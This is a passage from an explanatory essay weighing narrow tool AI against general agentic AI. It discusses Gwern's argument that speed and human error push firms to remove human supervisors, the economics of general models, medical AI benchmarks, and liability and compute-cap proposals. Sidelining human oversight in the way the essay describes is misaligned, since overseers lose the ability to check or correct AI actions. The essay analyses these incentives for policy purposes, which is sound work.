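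Goldfeder and colleagues answer that unlimited time and memory are irrelevant, because within their real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both sides are right by their own definitions, but Hassabis's definition is more useful here. People can learn, or at least understand, nearly all the tasks they want AI to do, and one person can learn a very wide range of those tasks.

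LeCun's claim also doesn't support the proposal to build narrow systems instead of general AI. If people are specialists, a machine with the same range of abilities would be a specialist too. It could still plan, persuade and write software, so calling it specialised wouldn't make it safer.

### The pressure to remove people

A buyer may want a system to act for them, not just advise them. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that this will push developers away from tools, which leave decisions to people, and towards agents, which act on their own. Drivers, for instance, want good directions only so that they can reach their destination.

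Speed is part of the reason. Suppose a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, and software makes the rest s times faster. The whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

If a trader's approval takes up half the time in a process, software that is ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster, and infinitely fast software would only double its speed. The faster the software becomes, the more a firm gains by removing the trader.

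People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", human players work with chess engines. At first the humans chose most of the moves, and later they picked among the engines' suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose what to study and which experiments to run, while a tool learns only from the data people give it. One of Gwern's examples is AlphaGo's self-play. Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help.

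The argument is persuasive about autonomy but much less relevant to breadth. AlphaZero learned by acting, but it only plays board games. Engines pushed people out of advanced chess without learning anything besides chess. Companies could remove every human supervisor and still build only narrow systems, which would pose a different danger from general AI.

Broad jobs are the exception, because an agent that runs a research laboratory without supervision has to understand experiments, budgets and people. Removing the human manager therefore requires a more general system. Aguirre concedes that his three properties are hard to keep apart, and he doubts in particular that anyone can easily build a very general, very capable system that others can't turn into an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that the labs are already trying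 to build agents because their customers want them.

Drexler expected less pressure of this kind. He argued that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that they can supervise AI research without slowing it down much. Both claims are plausible for a company planning its investments over the next ten years, but much less so for trading or for a military that has to react within seconds.

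### One model for many jobs

General models are also attractive because a developer can spread their cost over many jobs. Suppose a specialist model trained from scratch costs $50 million, while a general model costs $1 billion plus $1 million to adapt it to each job. Specialists are cheaper for up to 20 jobs, but for 200 jobs they cost $10 billion and the general model costs $1.2 billion. A company that expects to serve hundreds of industries will therefore build the general model, even if a specialist would be slightly better at each job.

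Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, but that language models had shown how one technology could provide many services. He still saw no persuasive reason to prefer a single powerful agent to a group of systems with separate tasks.

Evidence from medicine suggests that buyers may prefer a specialised product without needing a specialised model. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared OpenEvidence, an AI service for doctors that relies on language models, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts who already used OpenEvidence rated it well above all three for accuracy, usefulness and the quality of its sources, though they may have favoured it because they knew it.

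Extra medical training has a weaker record. *HIVMedQA* (2025) tested language models on questions about treating HIV. Apart from Google's MedGemma, the models with medical fine-tuning did no better than general ones, possibly because narrow training had weakened their general language ability. The dispute continues. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites a study that found general models ahead of specialised clinical tools, and a reply that the study's benchmarks were too limited to support that conclusion.

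### Changing the incentives

If the market favours general models, supporters of narrow systems have to change the incentives. Suleyman recognises this, describing a "collective action problem" in which developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster. He says companies and governments would have to coordinate to solve it.

Under Aguirre's more definite plan, developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be strictly liable for any harm, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. Developers of narrower or weaker systems could get protection from this liability by showing that their systems are limited. He would also cap the computation that companies may use to train and run AI. A system like AlphaFold would fall far below any cap aimed at the largest models.

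Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, think such measures are unnecessary. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades and believe people can keep control of it without drastic intervention. If they are right, restrictions meant for uncontrollable AI would do more harm than good. Their argument could hold even if narrow systems could supply most of what people want, because they see no need to give up general AI in exchange.

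A cap on computation is also a poor guide to how dangerous a small specialized system might be. Aguirre therefore makes an exception to his scheme. He says an expert system for virology should probably face stricter rules, even if it is narrow and never acts on its own, because someone could use it to make a weapon.
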